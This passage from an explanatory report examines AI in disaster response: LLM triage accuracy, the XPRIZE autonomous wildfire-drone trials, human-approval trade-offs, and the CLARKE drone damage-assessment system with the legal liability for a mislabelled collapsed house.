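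Those models date from 2025. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers newer ones, which answered patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference urgency level in 77.3% of 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70.7% and Grok 4.1 in 63.3%. The models also made *under-triage* errors, rating a patient as less urgent than they were:

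| Model | High-risk cases under-triaged |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 |
| Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 |

A patient may die waiting if rated too low, or take a place that somebody else needs if rated too high. The Cranfield scoring does not weight errors by their consequences. It deducts 5 points for overlooking a post about injured people and the same for mislabelling an appeal for donations. The level 2 classifier found only 51% of the posts about affected people, its worst result for any label and probably the one that matters most to rescuers.

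Disaster triage often means deciding who goes first. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of decision by giving GPT-5-mini the notes on two children and asking which was sicker. Across 228,104 emergency visits, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the difference in urgency was larger. The model had written clinical notes, which would not be available for a stranger under rubble. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) compared predictions from full hospital data with predictions from the sparser data of a mass-casualty scene, and found gaps between the two.

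Results also depend heavily on the model and the test. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites earlier studies in which agreement between language models and human raters ranged from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *DisastQA* (2026), a large test of disaster-response questions, found that general model rankings may not predict which models do best on such questions, so an agency cannot rely on those rankings.

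There is less evidence on planning. In *WhatIf* (2026), five emergency-preparedness professionals from one team tried a simulated evacuation in which language models played the people fleeing. They could watch the crowd move and ask individual characters about their decisions. The study looked at how planners use such a tool and did not test whether AI plans better than they do.

### Tracing a wrong decision

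Even if the accuracy figures are weaker than they look, fixed levels could help an inquiry. Suppose the system labels the post about the collapsed flats "infrastructure and utility damage", and the city sends a repair crew instead of rescuers. If the city has logged the evidence, the scores and the choice at every level, an investigator can trace the mistake to level 2.

If the classifier scored the wrong label highest, the people who trained it have to explain why. A likely reason is that it had only 686 examples of "affected individuals" among more than 9,000 posts. If the classifier scored the right label highest but the decision maker chose another, the investigator should look at the rewards that shaped the decision maker's choices. If both were right, someone made the mistake after the system had finished. A single model that turned all the evidence directly into a dispatch order would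 give the investigator much less to examine.

The log shows where an error began but not fully why, because both parts are neural networks. Dcruz and colleagues present traceability as an aim of the framework, but nobody in their experiment had to find the cause of a wrong decision. They also say practical use would require legal and ethical checks, and safety mechanisms for irreversible decisions.

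Operators in a real control room may not keep to the levels. SUDEM (2026), a disaster-management project at a Ukrainian university, warns that operators may bypass a step-by-step system and improvise when reports arrive faster than staff can process them. Unless they write down what they did, the log will have gaps at the busiest time, when mistakes are most likely.

A decision can be bad even when a complete log of it contains no apparent error. Suppose a drone takes a clear picture of a family's house with a cracked wall. The classifier labels the house "no damage", as it learned to do for minor damage of this kind, and the decision maker agrees. The answer is correct by the study's own key, but the family gets no help. Similarly, investigators could trace a Robodebt demand to a division by 26 and find no error in the arithmetic.

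The mistake here is in the categories, which someone chose before the disaster. The University of Birmingham's *Crisis computing and the edge of uncertainty* says that algorithms that classify events "define what counts as a crisis worthy of attention". Investigators looking into the cracked wall would need to find out who decided to count minor damage as no damage, and whether any building inspector had agreed.

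## Autonomous firefighting drones in the XPRIZE Wildfire trials

In June 2026, three teams competed in Alaska with machines meant to find a fire, fly to it and put it out without a pilot, whereas the Cranfield system only chose labels for pictures. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs competitions for large cash prizes, allowed ten minutes per fire in a test area of 1,000 square kilometres, about two-thirds the size of Greater London. No team won the grand prize, and Anduril, a large American defence company, missed its first two fires.

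### The task, and what people could still do

The contest is about catching fires while they are small. Extreme fires make up 3% of wildfires but cause more than 80% of the damage, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Contends in Semifinals of XPRIZE Competition to End Destructive Wildfires*.

XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) explains that each team had to watch the area for eight hours and respond to up to three controlled fires without human intervention. The machines also had to leave decoys alone. The journalist Mouallem reports in *How to win an XPRIZE* that University of Alaska volunteers lit a barbecue or campfire as a decoy and stood by to put out any fire the machines missed. The first prize was $3.5 million.

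The ban on human intervention did not cover preparations. Under XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, teams could place equipment in the test area beforehand, and they spent days surveying the site and planning where to put it. Staff from a University of Alaska drone centre managed the airspace, and the judges could confer with a team during a trial about whether to continue.

### How the three systems found and attacked a fire

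All three systems use AI to recognise signs of fire, and all of them check an alarm before dropping anything.

| Team | First detection | Confirmation | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril, United States | Infrared cameras on a tower, and aircraft scanning from above | Software combines the readings, and the firefighting drone checks again with its own infrared sensor | A Ghost-X drone drops balls of fire retardant |
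| Dryad Networks, Germany | Solar-powered sensors that pick up gases from smouldering material | An observation drone finds the fire with an infrared camera | A larger drone drops up to 100 litres of liquid |
| AURA Foresight, Britain and Australia | Cameras on raised platforms that look for smoke | A small drone uses a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder | Software coordinates a group of larger commercial drones |

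Dryad's sensors can react before there is any flame or visible smoke. The system depends on this early warning because, as XPRIZE points out, a drone can put out a new fire but not an established one. But somebody must first install the sensors throughout the forest.

AURA's cameras cover more ground, but the software has to calculate where the smoke is. It projects a line from the camera through the smoke in the picture and finds where that line meets the ground on a digital terrain map. A second camera gives another line, and the fire should be near where the two cross. If a camera's direction is off by one degree, a fire 15 km away will appear about 260 metres from its true position, so a drone has to take a closer look.

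Anduril's software, Lattice Fire, combines reports from many sensors into one picture and sends the nearest Ghost-X. A fixed rule could pick the nearest drone, but deciding whether the sensors have found a fire is much harder. Suppose two independent sensors each notice 90% of fires and wrongly react to 10% of decoys. If the software requires both to agree, it finds 81% of fires and attacks 1% of decoys:

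0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

If a detection by one sensor is enough to trigger an attack, the system finds 99% of fires but attacks 19% of decoys. No setting avoids both errors, so someone has to decide before the trial how many missed fires to accept for each decoy attack avoided.

### Missed fires, withdrawals and awards

XPRIZE's *Meet the Future of Autonomous Wildfire Response* (2026) announced five finalists in January. Two dropped out before the finals, Data Blanket and the Canadian company FireSwarm Solutions, which wanted to concentrate on selling its product. AURA took one of the vacant places a few weeks before testing.

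Wildfire Quest, a partnership between Californian high school students and drone companies, reached Alaska but did not compete. The US Federal Aviation Administration had not approved the capsule the team planned to drop, so it substituted vacuum-sealed bags of water released through a trapdoor. The team withdrew hours before its test, and XPRIZE would not tell Mouallem why.

Anduril had less than two of its eight hours left when it missed the second fire. The judges said it could withdraw, skip detection and demonstrate only its firefighting drones, or try a third fire, and it chose to try again. Mouallem describes a company with a tent full of laptops struggling to reconcile what its machines were detecting. That sounds like the problem of combining sensor data, though a faulty camera or badly placed tower could produce the same result.

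Dryad had been due to go first but had to wait for late equipment. Dryad Networks (2026) later announced that its sensors had detected a small fire within minutes and that its drone had "located and attacked" the fire without human involvement. The company did not say whether the drone put the fire out or how long it took. Dryad Networks' *Dryad Demonstrates Wildfire Detection and Suppression System Sensing, Locating and Extinguishing Fire* describes an earlier demonstration in which the system extinguished a fire less than 12 minutes after ignition.

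Whether 12 minutes from ignition exceeds the ten-minute limit depends on when the clock starts. In an early outline of the contest, XPRIZE proposed starting it once the fire was moving or had reached two metres across. A team whose sensor detected smouldering wood by smell could then gain several minutes before the clock started.

In September, Anduril received $2.2 million. The AURA team won $500,000, according to *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* (Attwood, 2026). Dryad also won an award. XPRIZE gave out $4.55 million that day across the whole competition, which included a separate contest for detecting fires from space (XPRIZE, 2026).

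These awards are a poor guide to how well the machines worked. The organiser's log of the finals describes each team's equipment in detail but includes no response times or counts of fires found and extinguished. A fire chief considering buying one of these systems would need those numbers, including the failures. No team won the grand prize, which required finding and suppressing a fire within ten minutes, and this suggests that nobody completed the full task.

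### What one minute of human approval costs

Imagine that the test area is a circle with all the drones at its centre. The distance to the edge is:

√(1,000 ÷ π) ≈ 17.8 km

Say the system needs one minute to detect a fire, one to confirm it and launch, and one to aim and drop the water. That leaves seven minutes of flight, so to reach a fire at the edge the drone must average:

17.8 ÷ 7 × 60 ≈ 153 km/h

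If a person takes one minute to approve the launch, only six minutes remain:

17.8 ÷ 6 × 60 ≈ 178 km/h

A drone that can't fly faster than 153 km/h will now reach only six-sevenths as far. Area shrinks with the square of distance, so it can cover only about 73% of the circle:

(6 ÷ 7)² ≈ 0.73

The minute of approval has put more than a quarter of the forest out of reach. (The University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives the test area as 700 square kilometres, which would reduce the original speed to about 128 km/h.)

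This argument against keeping a human in the loop assumes that the person must decide before the drone takes off. The drone could instead launch at once while the person studies the pictures and decides whether it may drop its water. Approval would add no delay if the person decided before the drone arrived, but a decision that depends on the drone's own close-up pictures would still cause some delay.

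Sending a scout first can delay the response far more than involving a person does. If the firefighting drone waits at the base until a scout has reached the fire and confirmed it, two flights have to fit into seven minutes, and each drone would need to average about 305 km/h. Launching both together avoids this delay but wastes some flights.

More bases also shorten the flight. If a square of 1,000 square kilometres is divided into four equal squares with a base in the middle of each, no point is more than about 11.2 km from a base. A drone can cover that distance in seven minutes at 96 km/h, or in six at 112 km/h. A fire service that wants a person to approve each launch could therefore make up for the delay by adding drones and bases.

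### What a fire service could authorise in advance

Under *advance authorisation*, an official decides before an emergency which actions a machine may take, where, and under what conditions. A fire chief might sign an order in May allowing drones to launch on any alarm in a closed section of forest that summer, and to drop water if an infrared camera confirms a fire and shows nobody within 50 metres. The chief answers for that order even if they are asleep when the drone flies. A person on duty may still be able to stop the drone, but how much that helps depends on the kind of mistake.

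When drones fail to detect a fire, people need a command to start a drone, not just one to stop it, so that a ranger who sees smoke can send a drone there. The chief can authorise observation flights on weak evidence, since an unnecessary flight does little harm. The chief can also require every alarm to go to a human crew at the same time as the drones. Otherwise the crew may wait for a drone that never finds the fire, and by then the fire may be too big for any drone to put out.

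A hundred litres of water weighs 100 kg and could kill someone it fell on. Authorising a drone in advance to drop water therefore makes most sense where the public is excluded and least sense at a campsite, where people are nearby and a fire may be lawful. Near people, a person should approve each drop, and anyone supervising needs to be able to cancel it until the water is released. After that the drop can't be stopped, and from a height of 30 metres the water reaches the ground in about two and a half seconds.

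Landowners and rangers also light fires deliberately, to clear dead vegetation before it feeds a larger blaze. XPRIZE (2026) wants beneficial fires to continue, so a system that attacked every heat source would be unacceptable. The fire service could give the system a register of permitted burns with their boundaries and hours, and have it call the person in charge if flames cross a boundary. Dousing a permitted burn usually means that the crew has to start again another day, but it can also injure people, because the crew is likely to be standing beside the fire.

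A firefighting drone could collide with a crewed aircraft, because helicopters and aeroplanes fly low over wildfires, often in smoke. If a drone at 153 km/h and a helicopter at 200 km/h fly straight towards each other, they approach at about 98 metres a second. From one kilometre apart, they would collide in roughly ten seconds, and an operator might take that long just to notice the problem.

The fire service and the aviation authority should agree on routes and maximum heights in advance, and the drone must be able to avoid aircraft by itself. An air controller should hold the stop command and be able to clear every drone from the area before a helicopter enters. The command must make the drone stop safely, for example by landing at an agreed spot, because a heavy drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall on whatever is below. After a collision, survivors and bereaved families may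 seek compensation.

The order also has to specify whether the drone should drop or hold if it gets no answer, either because the radio link fails or because the supervisor is busy with other drones. In an empty forest, waiting is probably the greater danger. Beside a village, a fire may threaten more homes, but a mistaken drop may also hit somebody, so I expect most chiefs would choose "hold" and send a crew.

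Conditions set in May can be wrong by August, for example if hikers ignore the closure or a logging crew gets permission to enter. Cranefield and Oren describe hypothetical earthquake robots that failed in this way because a rule about the age of maps prevented a survey flight they needed. Someone has to keep the order up to date and have the power to suspend it.

### Planned fires and real emergencies

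The Alaska trials exposed weaknesses that a demonstration in a car park would have hidden. Even so, success there would have been limited evidence that a system was ready for real fires. With three fires at most per team, luck matters a great deal. A system that succeeds only half the time would put out all three in one trial out of eight:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

A trial would also understate the share of alarms that are false in ordinary use. Suppose a system finds all three fires in an eight-hour trial and raises one false alarm, so that three of its four alarms are right. At the same rate, it would raise about 90 false alarms in a month of continuous watching. If there were only one real fire that month, about 99% of the drone's flights would be responses to false alarms, and the people supervising it might stop taking alarms seriously.

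The organisers reasonably chose a remote site, partly to reduce hazards on the ground before testing closer to homes. The trials could therefore provide little evidence of how the drones behave around residents trying to escape or firefighters moving through smoke. The drones also did not have to share the sky with the aircraft that normally fight large fires, because the university's staff managed the airspace.

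If the drone in the calculation flies at 153 km/h through the air against a 50 km/h headwind, it covers only about 12 km in seven minutes, instead of 17.8. XPRIZE wants systems that can work in heavy rain, wind and snow, but a few days of testing cannot cover all of those conditions. A thunderstorm can also start many fires within hours, so a service may have to choose which fire gets its only available drone, and putting out one planned fire does not test that choice.

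Lori Moore-Merrell, a former head of the US Fire Administration, called the finals "a genuine inflection point" but said that policies, purchasing and operating standards had to develop along with the machines. Fire services are starting more cautiously. NPR's *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (2026) describes firefighters in Aspen, Colorado, training that August with an AI-assisted drone about three metres by three and a half. A volunteer firefighter controlled it, and it was still unclear whether the drone is effective against wildfires.

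## Drone damage assessment and legal liability in disaster response

Firefighters in Aspen are still learning what an AI-assisted drone can do, but emergency managers have already used an AI system called CLARKE with drone pictures after two hurricanes in Florida. CLARKE sorts buildings by how badly they are damaged. If it marks a collapsed house as intact, a search team may drive past a survivor. Whether the survivor's family could win compensation depends on whom they sue and in which country.

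### From drone photographs to a damage map

Researchers at Texas A&M University developed CLARKE (Computer vision and Learning for Analysis of Roads and Key Edifices) because drone teams collect more images than experts can examine. At recent disasters, teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, according to Manzini, Perali and Murphy's *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025).

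The work passes through several hands:

1. A drone photographs an area from directly above.
2. The drone team's laptop stitches the pictures into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude.
3. The team uploads the image to a *data manager*, who runs CLARKE, or delivers it on a drive.
4. CLARKE lays the outlines of known buildings, from a public Microsoft database, over the image and labels each building.
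5. The data manager checks the labels.
6. The data manager puts the results in a shared store, as coloured maps and lists of addresses.

CLARKE is a machine-learning system trained on pictures of 17,624 buildings in six US disasters, part of a larger collection that 130 people labelled by hand. It labels individual pixels, then adds up the pixel labels inside each building's outline to choose one label for the building. On the map, green means no damage, yellow minor damage, orange major damage and red total damage, according to Carnegie Mellon University. A fifth label, "un-classified", covers buildings that fit none of these.

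This method depends on correctly placed building outlines. If an outline has shifted onto the neighbour's roof, CLARKE assesses that roof and assigns the result to the wrong address. A view from above can also miss damage, since a house can lose its ground floor and keep its roof.

### Hurricanes Debby and Helene

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, CLARKE assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes of computing. The researchers ran it remotely and inspected every result before sending any to emergency managers. Magill reports in *Inside the Drone-Powered ‘Magic Box’ for Emergency Management* (2025) that it has also helped search for a woman missing from a hiking trail in Japan.

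The inspection caught a failure at Dekle Beach, a small coastal community that Helene hit. The drone team had a poor connection and sent a reduced image in which each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground. CLARKE had been trained on much sharper images. It still labelled every building, but the researchers judged the labels invalid and withheld them. In *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025), Manzini, Perali and colleagues report that 82.6% of the labels changed when they later ran CLARKE on the full-size image, and 39.1% changed when they corrected the position of the building outlines. Those percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the team had moved.

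If a slow internet connection can change four out of five labels, someone has to notice when it happens, even though a change doesn't show which label was correct.

Emergency managers may not be looking for evidence of how well CLARKE performs. When the researchers trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies to use its results, only one question from the trainees was about the model's performance. They mostly wanted the results to fit their existing software and procedures. No one has yet measured whether CLARKE improved the decisions people made after the hurricanes.

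### The CURSE'26 exercise

On 19 May 2026, Florida State University ran the Catastrophic Unmanned Remote Sensing Exercise, or CURSE'26. Twenty agencies and non-governmental organisations in Florida and Missouri flew drones in their own areas and sent the pictures to a centre in Tallahassee. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine of the flights, which covered 320 buildings and about 50 kilometres of road. CLARKE took an average of three and a half minutes per flight, but uploading the pictures took around an hour.

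CLARKE labeled about 267 of 320 buildings correctly, for a micro F1 score of 0.834. Each building gets exactly one label, so the score equals the share of correct labels. Manzini and his co-authors consider the building assessment mature. They were encouraged that it worked in Missouri, because an earlier version had struggled with pictures from the mountains of Pennsylvania.

The score is weaker evidence than it looks. There had been no disaster, and only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. If the other 289 were intact, a program that called every building undamaged would have scored higher than CLARKE:

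289 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.903

That program would be useless to a search team. The exercise therefore can't show how often CLARKE would miss a collapsed house, and the researchers call it a weak test of the model on disaster damage. Their earlier test is a better guide. It used 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in the model's training data. The version used in 2024 scored 0.554 on a measure that gives each of the five labels equal weight, while random guessing scored 0.175. The building model in the exercise had a different design, so its score on that test could differ.

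The building results had three notable faults. One outline was drawn around a whole apartment complex as if it were a single building. CLARKE labelled a long factory "un-classified", perhaps because its training pictures included few large buildings. Shadows in early morning and late afternoon pictures also caused errors, so the researchers advise pilots to fly around midday or under cloud when they can.

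CLARKE's road assessment failed. It marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%, and on one flight it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Many of the road lines were out of position, so the software assessed the grass beside the road instead. Shadows, trees and dark tar also caused errors. The researchers concluded that this part of CLARKE was not ready for use in disasters.

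### How a wrong label reaches the search team

False alarms on roads are easy to spot, because a map full of red lines looks wrong to anyone who knows the town. A collapsed house wrongly marked green is harder to spot, because it looks the same on the map as the houses that are correctly marked green.

Manzini and colleagues describe the drone teams, the data manager and the emergency managers as working in silos. The pilot knows that the sun was low but doesn't see the damage labels. The data manager sees the pictures and labels but usually knows nothing about the flight. The emergency manager may download only a list of addresses, with no way to tell a wrong "no damage" label from a right one. Anyone in the command centre can then copy the list into a search plan, and the search team never learns that a computer chose the labels.

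The researchers therefore require a data manager with skills in machine learning who does more than glance at the output. Checking takes time. If a map shows 300 green houses and the data manager spends 15 seconds on each:

300 × 15 ÷ 60 = 75 minutes

A skilled person can save much of that time by first checking whether the outlines have shifted across a whole street, since one correction may fix dozens of labels. The data manager could also release the red labels immediately and mark the green houses "not yet checked". The search team could then start work without assuming that the green houses are safe.

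The researchers also recommend that drone teams run CLARKE on laptops in the field, which would avoid the hour-long upload. But this would require a machine-learning specialist, and few drone teams include one, so the researchers accept that field use may have to wait.

### The argument about negligent misrepresentation

Manzini and colleagues warn that using CLARKE without human oversight may be *negligent misrepresentation*, carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. They argue that the developers may be liable for the resulting harm if they neither correct the expectations emergency managers form about the map's accuracy nor restrict how people use it.

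The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, extends liability for careless false information to physical harm, including harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger. Those third parties could include a person trapped under rubble who never reads the damage map, because the map's developer knows that rescuers will read it.

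The weakest part of the argument is reasonable reliance. A court might decide that a professional who took a course on CLARKE's limits, and still treated every green label as certain, relied on it unreasonably. The researchers raise the argument only briefly, as a possibility, and it doesn't rest on any court ruling about CLARKE. It is still a sound warning to developers, who can take the simple precaution of printing the known faults on the map itself, where people who never took the course will see them.

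### A collapsed house marked as intact

Suppose a hurricane brings down Ruth's house in Florida and traps her inside. A drone photographs the street the next morning. In the image, the outline meant to mark her house falls on the neighbour's undamaged roof, so the system labels her house "no damage", and the data manager misses the mistake. The incident commander, who directs the rescue, sends the search team only to houses marked orange or red. Ruth dies that night, and her son sues.

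He will probably claim *negligence*. For each person or body he sues, he has to prove that:

- they owed Ruth a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care for her safety
- they *breached* it by taking less care than a reasonable person in their position would have taken
- the breach caused her death.

He has to show that each of these is more likely than not. Causation may be the hardest. Say that with a correct label there was an 80% chance of the team reaching Ruth in time, and a 60% chance of her surviving if it did:

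0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48

At 48%, he loses the case. If the first figure were 90%, the result would be 54% and he could recover full damages. Some American courts would award him part of the damages for the lost chance of survival, but they have done this mostly in medical cases.

The defendants may add that without AI nobody would have reached the street for two days. This argument doesn't defeat a claim about careless checking, because the court compares what happened with what would have happened if someone had checked the same map properly. It works better against a claim that the agency should never have used the system.

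To prove any of this, the son needs the original picture, the position of the outline, the software version, a record of what the data manager reviewed, and the time the commander opened the map. A court can order the defendants to hand over records, but only if somebody kept them. If the agency saved only the final list of addresses, he may never find out why Ruth's house was listed as undamaged.

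### The agency

Historically, nobody could sue an American government without its consent, a rule known as *sovereign immunity*. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many careless acts by federal employees. But its *discretionary-function exception* excludes claims based on an official's use of discretion, even if the official abused it.

The Supreme Court set out a test with two parts in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) and developed it in *United States v. Gaubert* (1991). The official must have had a choice, which is not so if a binding rule prescribed what to do. The choice must also be of a kind that involves public policy, such as how to divide limited money or staff. If a federal agency had run Ruth's rescue, the test would probably work out like this:

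| Decision | Does the exception protect the government? |
|---|---|
| Using AI maps instead of searching door to door | Probably, because it balances speed, staff and cost |
| Searching the worst-hit streets first | Probably, for the same reason |
| Skipping a check that a binding rule required | No, because the rule left no choice |
| Misreading a picture during the check | Unclear, because this takes judgement but hardly involves policy |

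The exception strongly protects the government in disasters. In *Freeman v. United States* (2009), a federal appeals court applied it to claims over deaths in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, because the national response plan had left officials to decide how to deliver food, water and medical help. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, contains a similar exception.

Discretion is a reason to keep a person involved in automated welfare decisions, but in disaster response it protects the government from having to answer in court for that person's choices. The exception also gives agencies a bad incentive to keep their guidelines vague. An agency that requires the data manager to check every house marked green becomes easier to sue when somebody skips one, while an agency with a vague guideline may keep its immunity.

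Ruth's rescuers would more likely work for Florida or one of its counties, and the federal Act doesn't cover them. Florida allows negligence claims against public bodies, but its courts protect planning decisions from those claims, and state law caps the payment unless the legislature approves more.

Ruth's son also has to show that the agency owed her a duty. Many American courts hold that an agency's duty to protect the public is not a duty to any particular person, unless the agency acted to take responsibility for that person's safety. His case would be much stronger if an emergency operator had told Ruth by phone that a team was coming and she had stopped calling for other help.

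English courts draw a similar line between failing to help and making things worse. In *Capital and Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the Court of Appeal held a fire authority liable because an officer had ordered a building's sprinklers turned off during a fire. It rejected claims against two other fire authorities, one whose crews left before checking for smouldering debris and one that lacked a working water supply. By this reasoning, the agency would not be liable merely for skipping Ruth's house. But if her neighbours had been digging and went home because the official map showed the house as intact, the agency would have made things worse.

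### The incident commander

The son is unlikely to succeed in suing the commander personally. When someone sues a federal employee for carelessness at work, the law generally makes the government the defendant instead. Florida protects its public employees from personal liability unless they acted in bad faith, with malice or with reckless disregard for safety.

Other laws protect people who come to help:

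- Under the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, an agreement among all the US states, a Missouri official sent to Florida has the same immunity as a Florida official. The compact doesn't protect wilful misconduct, gross negligence or recklessness.
- The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects many unpaid volunteers for public bodies and non-profit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence. It doesn't protect the organisations.
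- State "Good Samaritan" laws usually protect people who give emergency care without pay. They would probably not cover a company that sells damage maps.

Without these protections, the dispute would be about what a reasonable commander would have known. Searching red houses first is sensible when there are too few teams, but never returning to the green ones is harder to defend, particularly if the commander's training covered the system's errors. If nobody had warned the commander about those errors, blaming the commander would make them what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone."

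### The data manager

The data manager is best placed to catch the error because nobody else sees both the picture and the label. The manager plausibly owes a duty of care, since the job exists to prevent such mistakes.

Whether a data manager breached the duty of care depends on the working conditions. One who had 75 minutes to check 300 houses and approved them all in five minutes would have little excuse, because misaligned outlines are a known fault and a quick look at the street would have revealed one. If the agency had instead sent 3,000 houses and demanded the map within the hour, the managers who set the deadline would be the careless ones, even if the data manager's name is on the approval.

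An employer normally pays for harm caused by its employees' carelessness at work, so the son would sue the employer unless immunity prevented it. At CURSE'26 the data manager was one of the researchers, and in an arrangement like that, the same university would be responsible for both the software and the check.

### The developer

The developer owes a duty of reasonable care in designing the software, testing it and warning people about its faults. It would be hard to call Ruth's death a responsibility gap, a harm that nobody could have foreseen or controlled, because CLARKE's developers have published papers about misaligned outlines. A developer who knows of a fault like this and sells the software without a warning has probably breached the duty. A developer who required agencies to have a skilled data manager, and supplied the software only to those that did, would have a good defence.

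However, the developer and the agency may each know only part of the risk. The developer knows which pictures cause errors, and the agency knows that its search teams will skip houses labelled green. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that placing the whole burden on one party in such a chain makes it liable for things outside its knowledge and control. The paper adds that legal responsibility for a machine's failure depends on which risks people could foresee and what precautions they took. An agreement before the hurricane season could narrow this gap in knowledge by requiring the developer to disclose error rates and the agency to disclose how it will use the labels.

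A private company can't normally claim the government's immunity, but Texas A&M is a public university, so suing it could raise questions of sovereign immunity again. The son might also sue under *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but American courts disagree about when software counts as a product.

### The EU's new product liability rules

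The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness and counts software as a product. It covers products that enter the market or first go into service after 8 December 2026, so on 5 December the new rules were four days from applying. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, though a major update after 8 December can bring a system under the new rules.

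A directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Until a country passes its law, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

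If Ruth had lived in Germany and a company had sold the software there after the start date, her son would still have to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them. But several provisions would help him:

- The court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may only have to show that a defect, or its role in the death, is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.
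- The company can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the data manager, because another person's mistake doesn't lower its liability to the victim.
- A contract can't exclude the company's liability to him.

The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) also requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so, and its preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example. The son would argue that a damage map for rescuers is similar. The company would reply that the map only helps set priorities and that nobody expects it to find every victim. Printing a warning on the map would help the company less than in a negligence case because, according to the preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

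His biggest problem may be that the directive covers software but not information. In a 2021 case about the newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed copy with dangerously wrong health advice was not a defective product. If the agency ran the software itself, the son could argue that the software malfunctioned. If it only received a finished map from a company, as Florida's emergency managers do from the researchers, the company could argue that it had supplied information or a service. Courts will have to decide whether that difference matters when the same software error caused the mistake.

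Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is also exempt. But public funding alone doesn't exempt a product, because the preamble includes products made for publicly funded services. National law still governs claims against the agency and the commander, unless the agency altered the software so much that it counts as the manufacturer.

The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. The AI Act can require a developer to design for human oversight, but it doesn't give Ruth's son a claim for compensation.

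### Fault, strict liability or a public fund

A government could also pay the family from a compensation fund, without anyone having to win in court. New Zealand has run a broad scheme of this kind since 1974. It covers accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return people generally can't sue for compensation for them. Under such a scheme, Ruth's dependants could claim because a falling house killed her, whatever the map showed.

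| | Negligence claim | Strict liability for the developer | Public compensation fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| When would the family get paid? | If they prove carelessness and overcome any immunity | If they prove a defect that caused the death | If the death meets the fund's conditions |
| Who has a financial reason to prevent errors? | Anyone whom a court could find careless | The developer | Nobody, unless contributions rise with errors |
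| Would it deter people from helping? | It could deter rescuers who lack immunity | It could deter developers, especially small ones | Probably not |

In theory, negligence liability gives an agency a financial incentive to work carefully, but immunity removes much of that incentive. Strict liability puts pressure on the developer, who can improve the software for every agency at once, but not on an agency that cuts its checking staff. It could also drive out the researchers who supply such systems to emergency services, which would harm the survivors those systems would have helped find. The number of developers who would withdraw is unknown, and insurance would make the risk easier to bear.

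A fund is best for the family and worst for prevention. Like the Robodebt settlements, it could pay victims with taxpayers' money and cost the people responsible nothing. The government could instead charge the organisations that supply and use the maps. Suppose they assess 200,000 buildings a year and the fund pays $1 million for each of two deaths:

2 × 1,000,000 ÷ 200,000 = $10 per building

Charging developers more when their systems are linked to more deaths would be fairly arbitrary, because with only two deaths a year, each developer's count depends more on luck than on the quality of its system. It would be fairer to base the charge on how many collapsed buildings each system misses in an independent test. The test would also produce the figure that CURSE'26 could not.

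The EU directive allows countries to set up funds, preferably without public money, for victims when no liable party can pay them. Ruth's son might not qualify, since these funds are for people harmed by defective products and he may be unable to prove a defect. A fund for disaster victims would have to accept simpler evidence, such as proof that the house was labeled wrongly and that a search team passed it.

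The fund could pay him first and then recover the money from any agency or company that had been grossly negligent. Rescuers who made an honest mistake would face little risk of liability, but a company that hid a known fault could still owe a large sum. The fund would need the power to obtain the pictures and logs, and legislators would have to lift the agency's immunity for these claims.

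## Human supervision of rescue drones and robots

A compensation fund could pay Ruth's son, but only someone who noticed the misplaced outline in time could have saved Ruth. Her data manager could study a still map, but a supervisor of a team of rescue drones has to find mistakes while the drones are moving. In experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine, so engineers are trying to send supervisors fewer decisions and make each one easier to check.

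### Fifteen seconds per answer

Suppose one operator supervises 20 search drones, and each drone raises a question every five minutes, such as whether a red object in a tree is worth a detour. Five minutes is 300 seconds:

300 ÷ 20 = 15 seconds per answer

An operator who gets a question every 15 seconds has no time to study the map or talk to the ground crew. If a careful answer takes 30 seconds, the operator can answer only half the questions, and 60 are waiting after half an hour.

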